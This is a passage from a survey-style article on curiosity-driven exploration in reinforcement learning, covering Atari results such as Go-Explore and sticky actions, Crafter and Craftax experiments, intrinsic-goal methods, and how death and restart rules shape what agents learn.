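In two-player Pong, a curiosity-driven agent controlled both paddles. The score was meaningless because the agent was playing against itself, so episode length served as the measure. The rallies grew longer until they broke the emulator, which began to cycle through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. In the physics tasks, a simulated ant learned something like walking, and an agent controlling a paddle learned to strike two balls when they came nearby.

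In the side experiment, Burda and colleagues added a curiosity reward, with a weight of 0.01, to the ordinary score in five Atari games with rare rewards. They trained three agents per game for 100 million frames. Average scores rose in four of the five games, including from 1,783 to about 2,505 in Montezuma's Revenge, but fell from 5,020 to 3,036 in Private Eye. Three runs per game are too few to establish much. In Venture, the average rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, which is exactly what one successful run and two scores of zero would give. Burda and colleagues saw no large difference overall and suggested that the balance between the two rewards needed tuning.

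### Did the games' designers make curiosity work?

Burda and colleagues suggested that curious agents score points because designers tend to guide players through a game by putting new things to see along the route to success. In Super Mario Bros., walking to the right reveals new scenery and also leads to the end of the level. Breakout fits this explanation more loosely, since its designers gave points for breaking bricks, which also changes the picture.

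Pong is harder to explain this way. In the ordinary one-player game, the curious agent's episodes became longer while its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues concluded that it was maximising bounces instead of points. That makes sense, because a point ends the rally, which is the most eventful part of Pong. The agent learned to return the ball, which is most of the skill in the game, but not to win.

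In some games, novelty and points seem to conflict. Burda and colleagues name Atlantis and Ice Hockey as games where a curious agent can do worse than a random one. They give two possible reasons: points may have little to do with what the agent explores, or the agent may explore poorly. Only the first reason would count against the theory about designers.

Pitfall!, a jungle adventure, is another difficult case. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, it has only 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms, while many actions lose the player a few points. An agent that tries new things will usually lose points long before it gains any. Bellemare and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After 200 million frames, their agent, trained with A3C (a different learning algorithm from DQN), averaged about −156 points with the pseudo-count bonus and −9 without it.

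So the theory describes many games reasonably well but doesn't hold for human-designed worlds in general. It is also hard to test on ordinary games, because the same people designed both the layout and the scoring. A better experiment, which Burda and colleagues did not try, would keep a game's screens and rules but award points for different events. If the theory is right, the curious agent should then lose much of its advantage over random play.

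The simple images in Atari games could also help a curious agent, regardless of where the points are. Features from a random network, which isn't trained to pick out the important parts of a screen, worked almost as well as learned ones. Burda and colleagues saw this as a sign that popular video game tests may be less visually complex than people had thought. They expected learned features to matter more in complex environments.

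The games are also nearly deterministic, so a good enough forward model could learn to predict any familiar event, and high prediction error would mostly indicate something new. Randomness keeps the error high even for familiar events, as the noisy television did in the maze.

The large-scale study did not separate the effects of design, simple images and predictability. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of tests built on Game Boy games, states that curiosity can entirely replace extrinsic reward in simpler environments like Atari, but is not enough to finish the more complex Game Boy games. This overstates the Atari results, since curious agents lost to random play in some games. For the Game Boy games, *GameBoyWorlds* instead uses curiosity to search for interesting stretches of play. The agent gets a reward for screens unlike those it has already seen, and it regularly discovers uses of a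 game's special mechanics.

### Comparing bonuses on the same agent

Papers that introduced a new curiosity bonus often also used a newer learning algorithm or trained their agents for longer, so a higher score could come from those changes rather than better exploration. Ali Taïga and colleagues removed these differences by adding each bonus to the same agent, an improved version of DQN called Rainbow. They trained every agent for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and their curves for Montezuma's Revenge average five runs with different random seeds.

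They compared three bonuses: pseudo-counts, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation. They also tested epsilon-greedy exploration alone and NoisyNets, which gives no reward for novelty but varies an agent's behaviour by adding random noise to its network.

On Montezuma's Revenge, agents with bonuses reliably reached 2,500 points and often went further, while epsilon-greedy exploration did poorly. Pseudo-counts, a bonus from 2016, reached about 5,000 points, and the newer bonuses did no better. Ali Taïga and colleagues add that the methods scored higher than in their original papers, mostly because Rainbow is a stronger agent than the ones those papers used.

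The advantage largely disappeared in other games. On five of the six games they counted as hard exploration games, agents with bonuses did about as well as agents with epsilon-greedy exploration, and all remained well below human level. In Gravitar, epsilon-greedy exploration did significantly better. A method's rank on Montezuma's Revenge did not predict its rank on the other hard games.

One reason may be that some of these games were no longer so hard to explore. Researchers had called them hard because DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration failed at them, but Rainbow did much better with the same exploration. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that Rainbow did better because it improved credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a reward.

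They also tested four easy games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders. A bonus can hurt in such games because it changes what the agent is trying to maximise, and an agent that already finds plenty of points gains little from seeking novelty. Pseudo-counts lowered the score in every game but Seaquest. Random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module matched epsilon-greedy exploration. The paper's general conclusion, that bonuses typically hurt performance on easier games, therefore fits pseudo-counts better than the other two methods. NoisyNets gave the most consistent results across all the games, although it did little on Montezuma's Revenge.

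Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their comparison. Their version of random network distillation used only the bonus formula, without other techniques that the original paper had found critical to its final performance, so their results fairly test the formula but not the complete method. They also tuned every method except NoisyNets on Montezuma's Revenge, which may have made the bonuses look better there and worse elsewhere. Some of the published high scores also came from training about ten times as long.

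*On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taiga, 2020), the full version of the same study, concluded that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may come more from changes in the agents' architecture than from better exploration. Good results on this one game may also have hidden how slowly exploration research was progressing.

### Sticky actions and Go-Explore

Determinism also lets a program do well from memory, without using the screen image. Machado and colleagues tested one such program, the Brute, which stores every sequence it has tried in a tree, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move in case it leads to something better. In an earlier test under different rules, the Brute had outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

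Sticky actions are meant to stop such programs from succeeding. The game sometimes repeats the previous action, so a memorised sequence soon stops matching what is on the screen. In Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148 when Machado and colleagues turned sticky actions on. DQN, which reacts to the screen, scored 673 without them and 687 with them.

A common alternative was to begin each game with a random number of idle moves. This varies the starting point but leaves the rest of the game deterministic, so a program like the Brute still does well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can be too harsh. In Q\*bert, a player who makes a single wrong jump off the pyramid loses a life. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before it reaches the edge, and the earlier move will probably have stopped repeating by then.

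Machado and colleagues wanted sticky actions in both training and testing. Go-Explore, an algorithm from Uber AI Labs, forced researchers to consider whether they were necessary in both. Ecoffet and colleagues designed it to fix two problems they saw in curious agents. The first, detachment, arises because intrinsic reward gets used up. An agent may half-explore one area, wander into another, and later find no reward left along the path back to the first. The second, derailment, happens when returning to a promising place takes a long and exact series of moves, which the agent's random exploratory moves disrupt.

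Go-Explore's answer is to keep an archive of places and return to them directly. In the version without any special knowledge of the game, exploration works as follows:

1. The program shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. Screens that look identical at this size count as the same cell.
2. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones, such as those it has seldom visited.
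3. It restores the state of the emulator that it saved when it reached that cell.
4. It takes random actions for up to 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
5. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with the saved state and the moves that led there. If it has found a route to an old cell that scores higher, or that is shorter and scores the same, it replaces the old entry.

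This phase uses no neural network and no intrinsic reward. It depends on saving and restoring the game, which the Atari software had allowed from the beginning. Because the game was deterministic, the program could instead have replayed the moves leading to each cell, but restoring saved states reduced the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.

Within 1.2 billion frames, 57 of 100 runs completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The average run visited 35 rooms. In 51 of the 57 successful runs, the highest-scoring route used a little-known bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room and collect gems forever. Ecoffet and colleagues excluded these routes from the next phase. The bug shows why a high score alone is poor evidence of exploration.

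At this point the program had only lists of moves, which would fail under sticky actions. The second phase turned them into a policy that reacts to the screen. The agent started near the end of a successful route and trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm until it scored at least as well as the original route. The starting point then moved back a little at a time until the agent could play the whole route from the beginning. This worked in only 40% of attempts with a single route, but in all five attempts with ten routes. The final policies averaged 43,763 points in tests with sticky actions and idle starts, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier curiosity-driven agents.

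Most rival methods, however, trained with randomness throughout, while Go-Explore trained with it only in the second phase. Ecoffet and colleagues defended this by distinguishing between two kinds of problem and proposing separate benchmarks for them. Engineers often train a robot in a simulator and care only whether it works reliably afterwards, so they have no reason to avoid saved states. An animal, or a robot that learns in the real world, can't go back to an earlier moment. Separate benchmarks are reasonable, but they also mean that Go-Explore's 2019 scores don't belong in the same ranking as scores from agents that trained with sticky actions.

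A follow-up paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), extended the method to 11 games. The table gives average scores for the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues listed as having rare rewards. All the final tests used sticky actions, and the program had no special knowledge of the games.

| Game | Best earlier method | Average human | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
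| Freeway | 34 | 30 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,351 | 7,588 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 95,756 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 12,326 | 19,671 |
| Venture | 1,916 | 1,187 | 2,281 |

Scores rose much further when the researchers told the program what to keep track of. With cells defined by the player's room and position, the level and the keys, the program averaged 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Someone had to know that rooms and keys matter in this game, and in a world with many possible activities it is much less obvious which differences between situations are worth storing.

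The paper also includes a test with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. An agent with a visit-count bonus, using the same cells as Go-Explore, never found the reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used in its exploration phase. So returning before exploring also helps outside Atari, although this test still relied on saved states. Another version of Go-Explore uses a trained policy to return to cells instead, which allows it to handle randomness throughout training.

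These results are slightly awkward for curiosity research, because a program with no curiosity reward did better than curious agents on their most famous test. The program took random actions and kept a record of the places it had visited.

### What researchers use Atari for in 2025 and 2026

Montezuma's Revenge is still a standard test for new exploration methods. Hou and colleagues tested their learning-progress reward on it and report that the agent made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) tests a search method on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture with sticky actions, as well as on simulated robotics tasks. The paper describes another bug in Montezuma's Revenge and a rule needed to keep the program from exploiting it.

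Go-Explore has become a baseline for newer methods. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares its program with Go-Explore under identical Atari settings. For Montezuma's Revenge, it uses Go-Explore's cells, reading the level, room, keys and position from the game's memory. The researchers fixed the settings specific to their method on a separate set of worlds before running any Atari game. This avoids the problem, pointed out by Ali Taïga and colleagues, of researchers tuning a method on the same game they then used to promote it.

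Some work needs only a small part of a game. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses just the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent can earn at most 400 points. That room is enough to test whether an agent can plan for a delayed reward, but it requires very little exploration. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) is also about options, which are reusable skills that last several steps.

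Other researchers test on both Atari and more open worlds. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) evaluates one method on simplified Atari games, on ten of the games Bellemare and colleagues classed as hard, and on Craftax. Testing the same method in both kinds of world indicates more directly than comparing separate papers whether success in arcade games carries over.

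Atari games are also used outside curiosity research. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take in images and text, on 20 fast-paced games. A harness gives the model its instructions, stores its memory and carries out its actions. The game pauses while the model prepares its answer, which may contain several actions. Without the pause, slow models would have little chance. In the shooting game Assault, for example, an enemy projectile reaches the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model understands positions and movement, but not how quickly it reacts.

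Speed remains a selling point for new versions of the software. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds Atari games to run on graphics processors, so that an agent can complete 100 million training steps in under an hour on a single A100 chip. Researchers can also modify the games, for example to check whether an agent understands what causes what or merely relies on some visual detail. If they can change the scoring rules too, they could test whether curious agents score points because of how the designers made the games.

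## What open-ended sandboxes show about exploration

Go-Explore succeeded in Atari games by remembering places and returning to them. In most open-ended sandboxes, those places no longer exist in the next episode. Making useful discoveries in these sandboxes also takes more skill, and experimenting can use up materials or kill the agent. These conditions make the usual curiosity rewards less informative.

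### A new map every time

A Crafter map is 64 by 64 squares, and the agent sees a 9-by-7 section at a time. Even if those 63 squares could only be grass, trees or stone, there would be 3^63 possible views, or about 10^30. Most of these never occur because the terrain comes in patches, but an agent will still rarely see exactly the same view in two episodes, apart from plain grass or open water.

An exact visit count would stay at 1 for most views, so the bonus 1/√N would stay at its maximum of 1. The agent would get the same bonus for seeing another patch of woodland as for finding its first iron. The bonus would drop only if the agent stood still, so the agent could learn little from it except to keep moving.

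Bonuses based on neural networks work better, because a network trained on thousands of woodland views usually makes only a small error on the next one. Another approach measures novelty separately in each episode. Matthews and colleagues describe one such method, E3B, which fits an ellipse around the features of the states visited so far in the episode and rewards the agent for moving far outside it.

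Methods that store places have more trouble when the world changes from game to game. Matthews and colleagues argue that Go-Explore can search a game so thoroughly only because the game is the same every time and mostly deterministic. They conclude that games like Montezuma's Revenge are no longer suitable for advancing exploration research. Even the version of Go-Explore that uses a trained policy to return to stored places needs those places to exist in each new game.

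### From wood to a diamond

To collect a diamond in Crafter, an agent has to:

1. Collect wood from trees.
2. Use some of the wood to build a table.
3. Make a wooden pickaxe at the table.
4. Mine stone and coal with it.
5. Make a stone pickaxe at a table.
6. Build a furnace out of stone, next to a table.
7. Find iron and mine it with the stone pickaxe.
8. Make an iron pickaxe from wood, coal and iron, close to both a table and a furnace.
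9. Find a diamond and mine it.

The agent can try any action at any time, but an action does nothing if its requirements are missing. An agent with no materials can try to make an iron pickaxe a thousand times and see no effect. It can't discover what the action does until it is good at the earlier steps.

If the agent completes each of the nine steps 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will get a diamond in about 39% of episodes (0.9⁹). At 50% per step, it will succeed about once in 512 episodes. Modest gains in skill at each step can therefore greatly increase how often an agent reaches the later discoveries.

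Trained agents get stuck towards the end of the chain. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports on an agent trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm) in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. After 10 billion steps, it collected a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 test episodes. It still struggled with two achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant, each of which is the last in its chain. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) gives success rates for the larger Craftax after 1 billion steps, averaged over five seeds. The agent collected one piece of wood practically every time when that was the goal. It succeeded 90% of the time when the goal was nine pieces of wood and 96% of the time when it was one piece of stone, but only about 1% of the time when it was a sapphire or a ruby.

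An average reward can hide this problem. Matthews and colleagues call Craftax-Classic solved because PPO reaches 90% of the maximum reward after 51 minutes on one graphics processor. But an agent could get about 91% of the achievement reward by always completing the same 20 of the 22 achievements and never the other two.

### Why new images reward walking

An agent that gets a bonus for new observations will earn much of it by walking, because walking changes the part of the map it sees. In Craftax-Classic, the observation can be a list of 1,345 numbers instead of an image. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), 1,323 of these describe the visible map and only 12 describe the agent's inventory. Each square on the map has a number for each type of terrain, which is 1 if that terrain is there and 0 if it isn't.

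If novelty is measured by the squared difference between the old and new observations, taking a step can count as a thousand times as novel as making the agent's first tool, a wooden pickaxe. A step shifts everything in view by one square. If this changes the terrain at ten positions, twenty numbers flip between 0 and 1, so the squared difference is 20. Making the pickaxe uses one piece of wood and adds one pickaxe. The game divides these counts by 10, so two numbers change by 0.1 each, and the squared difference is 0.02.

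A forward model narrows the gap because it can learn how the squares already in view will shift. But a step sideways also reveals seven previously unseen squares, and if the model is confident but wrong about three of them, its squared error is 6. The model will soon learn what making a pickaxe does, but unexplored terrain, a little like a noisy television, stays partly unpredictable because every generated map is new.

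Other ways of measuring novelty would give different ratios. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, for instance, should put more weight on crafting, since its features have to help identify the agent's action. The agent does need to walk to find iron, but a bonus dominated by new terrain gives it little reason to stop and make the pickaxe it needs to mine the iron.

### What exploration costs

In an Atari game, the worst result of a failed experiment is usually having to restart the same game. In Crafter and NetHack, an experiment can use up items. Crafter's iron sword and iron pickaxe both require iron, which is scarce. An agent that uses its only piece to try making the sword can't make the pickaxe it needs to mine diamonds until it finds more iron. In NetHack, reading an unknown scroll uses it up.

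Exploring also takes time. The PPO agent that found diamonds in 35.0% of episodes had a median episode length of 632 steps. Only five of its 10,000 episodes reached the 10,000-step cap, and a Crafter episode otherwise ends only when health runs out, so almost all of them must have ended in death. The agent typically had a little over 600 steps to explore and complete the whole chain.

Agents also give up some achievements to pursue others. In Craftax, harder achievements are worth 3, 5 or 8 points instead of 1. Matthews and colleagues found that as training went on, agents defeated fewer zombies, which live only on the surface, and the strongest agent never grew and ate a plant. This was sensible given the rewards, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If an agent rarely completes an achievement, it may never have learned how, or it may have found something that earns more reward.

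### A curious agent in a room with objects

*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) studied curiosity in a world with no score and no chain of prerequisites. The agent was a sphere with a camera in a simulated 10 by 10 metre room. The room contained one or two objects from a set of 16 shapes, such as cones and cylinders. The agent could move, turn, and push or twist any object in view and within two metres.

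The agent learned a world-model and a self-model. The world-model was an inverse model, which predicts what action the agent took. The self-model predicted how large the world-model's errors would be over the next several steps after any given action, and the agent favoured actions with large predicted errors. This is close to prediction-error curiosity, but it uses the error of an inverse model. Predicting several steps ahead also let the agent head for a distant object where it expected errors.

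At first the agent mostly moved around and ignored the objects. Once its world-model had learned the effects of its own movement, it turned to the objects, and the error rose again. Haber and colleagues counted a frame as play if an object was in view and within reach. By this measure, the agent played in 61.1% of frames, compared with 0.40% for a control agent that trained the same world-model but acted at random. With two objects, the agent also learned to gather both and play with them together when its self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, but not when it predicted only five.

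Playing helped the agent learn. On test data with an object within reach, it identified the force it had applied 51.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the control agent. Its visual features were also better for recognising which of the 16 shapes was in view, with 28.5% accuracy compared with 12.3%.

The amount of play depended heavily on what the agent had to predict. An agent that predicted future features, much as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module does, played in only 12.8% of frames. The room also made play more likely, because it contained only the objects and a floor and walls that never changed. So the experiment shows that curiosity can lead an agent to objects without a game designer's score, but not that a curious agent would pick out useful objects in a crowded world.

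Haber and colleagues also point out a weakness in the reward. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, nothing moves, however hard it pushes. The images then don't contain enough information to work out the force, so the error stays high and the agent can keep earning reward by pressing.

### Adding curiosity to the Craftax score

Craftax is a much richer world than Haber's room, with nine floors and 65 achievements, but it has a built-in reward, up to a maximum of 226. Matthews and colleagues trained PPO agents for 1 billion steps with ten seeds per method. They compared plain PPO, PPO with memory, and PPO with one of three curiosity bonuses: random network distillation, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or E3B.

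None of the exploration bonuses improved the reward, and E3B significantly reduced it, but memory did help. No agent made progress on the harder achievements, and training for 10 billion steps instead of 1 billion barely improved the result. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the ordinary rewards were frequent enough for agents to learn from, so a bonus mainly distracted them. E3B did best at eating a plant, which suggests that its bonus led the agent to try different things, though not the ones that earned the most reward.

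A 2026 comparison found much the same for random network distillation. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* introduces RePPO, a version of PPO that explores without a bonus. It values a policy by the best of several tries instead of the average. Suppose exactly one of two levers pays out 1, and there is a 75% chance that it is the left one. With a single try, the agent should always pull the left lever, for an expected payout of 0.75. With two tries of which only the better one counts, always pulling left still gives 0.75, but pulling left with a probability of 0.75 on each try gives about 0.81, so the objective itself rewards varied actions. The method also allows fractional numbers of tries, and 1.2 worked best on Craftax.

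The table gives average rewards after 1 billion steps as a percentage of the maximum, with five seeds per method. An entropy bonus is a small reward for keeping the choice of action random, regardless of what the agent has seen before. The third row shows a version of PPO that, like RePPO, estimates the value of every available action.

| Agent | No entropy bonus | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
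| PPO | 9.31% | 11.66% |
| PPO with random network distillation | 9.62% | 11.68% |
| PPO with action values | 9.31% | 11.85% |
| RePPO, 1.2 tries | 11.87% | Not tested |

Random network distillation added 0.31 percentage points without the entropy bonus and 0.02 with it, less than its standard deviations across seeds of 1.54 and 0.30 points. The entropy bonus added more than 2 points. RePPO, which did not use the bonus, only matched the best of the other agents.

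The paper distinguishes random variation in individual actions from deep exploration, which is a consistent search over many steps. RePPO's behaviour looked more like random variation. It scored about 12% of the maximum, or about 27 of the 226 points, so this kind of exploration seems to have helped only with the easier parts of the game.

The best results are somewhat higher. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (November 2025) described the original game as unsolved, with the best agent averaging 18% of the maximum reward. *CODE-SHARP* (February 2026) stated that no algorithm trained on Craftax was known to have got past the first four levels. One of the game's designers, with unlimited time to think before each move, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run.

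### Curiosity without the score

If frequent rewards made curiosity redundant in Craftax, the choice of bonus should matter more when there are no other rewards. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, trained agents in Craftax-Classic on intrinsic reward alone. Their method, C-TeC, learns features that place a state and action close to the states that usually follow. The intrinsic reward is the distance between the present and a state the agent actually reached later:

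i(t) = ‖φ(s(t), a(t)) − ψ(s(later))‖

Here φ encodes the current state and action, and ψ encodes the later state. The reward is high where the future is hard to predict. An agent standing beside a table with wood and stone could do many different things next, so it may get a higher reward than an agent in an empty meadow.

In Craftax-Classic, C-TeC agents completed more achievements than agents trained with random network distillation, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or E3B, the three bonuses that had failed to help in Craftax. This fits the idea that frequent rewards had hidden differences between exploration methods. The evidence is indirect, because Craftax-Classic is a much smaller game. A better test would run the same bonuses in the full game with all of its rewards, only a few, and none.

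Mohamed and colleagues also compared C-TeC with ETD, which rewards an agent for reaching states far from those it visited earlier in the episode. C-TeC did significantly better in Crafter, but results on three robotics tasks were mixed. The researchers suspect that considering what a state makes possible later is more useful in Crafter than seeking states that differ from past ones. Some of the gap may come from tuning, because they tried several settings for C-TeC and kept the best one, but used ETD's published settings.

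Empowerment also concerns what an agent could do next. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimate it by training a set of skills, each a different way of behaving labelled z. A state has high empowerment if the agent's later situation reveals which skill it was using:

𝔈(s₀) = max over skill policies of I(Z; S₊ | s₀)

This formula replaces the single actions in the earlier one with skills, and S₊ is a state reached some time after s₀. If every skill leaves an agent empty-handed, its empowerment is zero. If it has materials and can choose equally well among four distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. A second policy learns to seek out states where empowerment is high.

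In Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues measured outcomes only by the agent's inventory. Walking doesn't change the inventory, so the agent can't gain empowerment just by reaching different places. They left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over health would include being able to lower it. Early in training, their agents made and used tools, and built houses at night when enemies appeared. Nobody had rewarded them for building houses, but measuring only the inventory had already directed them towards collecting and crafting.

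### Goals the agent sets itself

A curious agent can also set itself goals and practise reaching them. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) tested this in XLand-MiniGrid, a flat grid version of XLand. Each world was a 13-by-13 grid divided into four or six rooms, and the agent could see only a 5-by-5 area. Each world also had its own rules for what happens when objects meet. In the harder worlds, the agent had to trigger up to two of these rules before it could reach the goal, while other rules led to dead ends.

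The environment gave no reward during pre-training. Instead, the system, ULEE, generated its own tasks:

1. A search agent explores the world, earning more for reaching situations that the main agent would find hard to reproduce.
2. A neural network estimates the difficulty of each situation, defined as how often the main agent would still fail after several episodes of practice.
3. The system picks a situation with an estimated difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9 and makes it the goal.
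4. The main agent tries to reach the goal over several episodes, remembering what happened in the earlier ones.

The limits on difficulty matter because an agent learns little from goals it always reaches or never reaches. Measuring difficulty after the agent has practiced also keeps goals that look impossible at first but that it can learn to reach.

Pappalardo then tested the main agent on new tasks without telling it the goals, using four seeds. Within 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many goals as either an agent acting at random or one pre-trained with DIAYN, an earlier method for learning distinguishable skills. But in two of the three sets of worlds, the main agent earned no reward on 60% of the tasks, even after a series of practice episodes.

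The result also depended on what counted as a goal. In one version, the agent had to reproduce the number of objects of each kind in the world; in another, it had to reproduce the exact layout, including its own position. Object counts worked better on the XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Pappalardo also tried both versions on ordinary MiniGrid tasks. Agents trained with object counts averaged a return of 0.75 at unlocking a door, while those trained with exact layouts averaged 0.02. Agents trained with exact layouts did better at crossing an empty 16-by-16 room, averaging 0.53 compared with 0.23 for object counts, but this difference is uncertain because results varied a lot between seeds. Still, the pattern resembles the one in Crafter, where rewards for new views favour walking and rewards based on the inventory favour crafting.

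### Success without much exploration

An agent can get far in a sandbox if people have already done much of the exploring. In the NetHack Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2021 conference, hand-written bots beat learned agents. Programmers can build what they know about the game into a bot, such as which monsters are safe to eat, so the bot doesn't have to discover it. According to Matthews and colleagues, neither kind of program could complete the game. The results suggest that learned agents lacked a lot of useful knowledge, and that a high NetHack score is poor evidence of exploration.

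Demonstrations have played a similar role in Minecraft. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) used about 70,000 hours of online video to train an agent to imitate human players, then rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent learned to make the pickaxe in some episodes, while one trained from scratch with the same rewards achieved almost nothing. DreamerV3 (Hafner et al., 2023) later collected diamonds without demonstrations, but its designers still guided it by rewarding each of 12 milestones on the way, starting with the first log.

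PPO's success in Craftax-Classic is another of these cases, since PPO received a reward for each achievement and no curiosity bonus. The agents trained by Mohamed and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues are better evidence about exploration because they learned without task rewards. They also achieved less, making early tools and shelters rather than completing a game.

### The case for smaller worlds

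When an agent fails in a large sandbox, it is hard to tell why. A Craftax agent that never gets past the first dungeon may explore badly, forget where the ladder is, or lose its fights. In experiments by Matthews and colleagues, memory helped more than any of the curiosity bonuses, so exploration was probably not the only problem.

The layout of the world also affects an agent's results. In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained agents partly on edited maps, made by swapping squares near the starting point. One of these agents collected diamonds in more than 30% of runs on the edited maps but in only 7% on ordinary ones, probably because the edited maps had more resources nearby.

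In a small world, a researcher can change one thing at a time, as Burda and colleagues did when they put a television in their maze. MiniHack lets researchers do this with parts of NetHack. In an example from Samvelyan, a few lines of text specify two rivers of lava, water or ice, two random monsters, trees on 5% of the floor, and a staircase. A researcher can delete the line for the monsters to get the same kind of level without them, then compare how agents explore the two.

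Success in small worlds doesn't always carry over, however. In earlier tests with generated worlds, E3B had done better than bonuses for novelty over all of training, but it was the only bonus that clearly made agents worse in Craftax. The small worlds had shown that rewarding novelty within an episode can be useful, but not how that reward would compete with 65 others.

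## How death and restarts shape what a curious agent learns

In the Crafter tests, almost every episode ended with the agent's death. What a curious agent learns from dying depends heavily on whether the experimenter sends the learning algorithm an end-of-episode signal and where the agent reappears. Depending on these choices, the same curiosity reward can produce a careful agent or a reckless one.

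### What the end-of-episode signal gives away

A learning algorithm estimates the return from each situation by adding the reward just received to its estimate of all later rewards. When death triggers the end-of-episode signal, the algorithm sets the estimate of later rewards to zero, whatever appears on the screen next. The agent therefore learns to avoid death if the estimated return from staying alive is positive, and to seek it if that return is negative.

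Suppose an agent's only reward is +1 for every step it is alive. With a discount factor of 0.99, living forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while dying after ten steps has a return of about 9.6. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues point out that this reward is enough for a high score in Breakout, where keeping the ball in play also earns points. The reward doesn't depend on bricks or points, but it still conveys much of the game's goal. If the reward is −1 per step instead, living forever has a return of −100 and dying on the next step has a return of −1, so the agent tries to end the episode as soon as possible.

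In a world without an end, subtracting 2 from every reward would lower every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy would stay the best. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied what happens when death is possible, using an idealised agent that knows exactly how its world works. They defined death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. For an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is zero forever. They proved that if rewards are never negative, and some other action has a value above zero, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will always take such an action when one is available. Martin and colleagues warn that agents that people can build in practice may behave differently.

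The same bias appears in imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's demonstrations. In one common method, a second network rewards the agent for behaving like the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that rewards that are always positive cause "survival bias" and rewards that are always negative cause "termination bias". An agent with survival bias may put off finishing a task because finishing would stop the rewards. The paper's remedy is a reward that can have either sign. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) instead treats the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward, r(end), so the return at the last step becomes

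r(T) + γ·r(end) / (1 − γ)

If the program learns from the expert's demonstrations to assign a reward of 0.5 to each step after finishing, and γ is 0.99, finishing adds 49.5 to the return.

Prediction-error curiosity can bias an agent toward survival because its reward, a squared error, is never negative. With an end-of-episode signal at death, the agent would have a reason to stay alive even when little in the game was hard to predict. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal. When the agent died, the algorithm kept counting the rewards expected after the restart, which made death an ordinary event, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

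Burda and colleagues' agents still avoided dying, because death returned them to a familiar start that gave them little reward. The researchers add that earlier studies of agents without extrinsic reward had overlooked the effect of the end-of-episode signal. Some of the skill in those studies may have come from that signal rather than from curiosity.

### What a restart costs

An agent at the edge of the area it knows might get a curiosity reward of 1 for each step it stays there, and no reward elsewhere because everywhere else is familiar. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the edge is worth 100. If the agent dies and needs k steps to get back, its return is 0.99^k × 100.

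| What happens after death | Return from dying | Loss compared with staying |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reappears on the spot | 100 | 0 |
| Restart 10 steps away | 90.4 | 9.6 |
| Restart 100 steps away | 36.6 | 63.4 |
| Restart 500 steps away | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| An end-of-episode signal, with no further reward counted | 0 | 100 |

The agent has the same curiosity reward in every row, but an observer would see no survival behaviour in the first case, moderate caution when the walk back is short, and strong survival behaviour in the last two cases. The discount factor also matters. At 0.999, staying gives a return of 1,000 and dying when the walk back takes 100 steps gives about 905, so the restart reduces the return by less than 10% instead of 63%.

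The restart rule also changes how much risk is worth taking. In the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues imagine a player called Alice who tries a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If the attempt ends in game over, she loses the time it takes to play through familiar parts again. If game over instead ended all her future rewards, she might be far too cautious.

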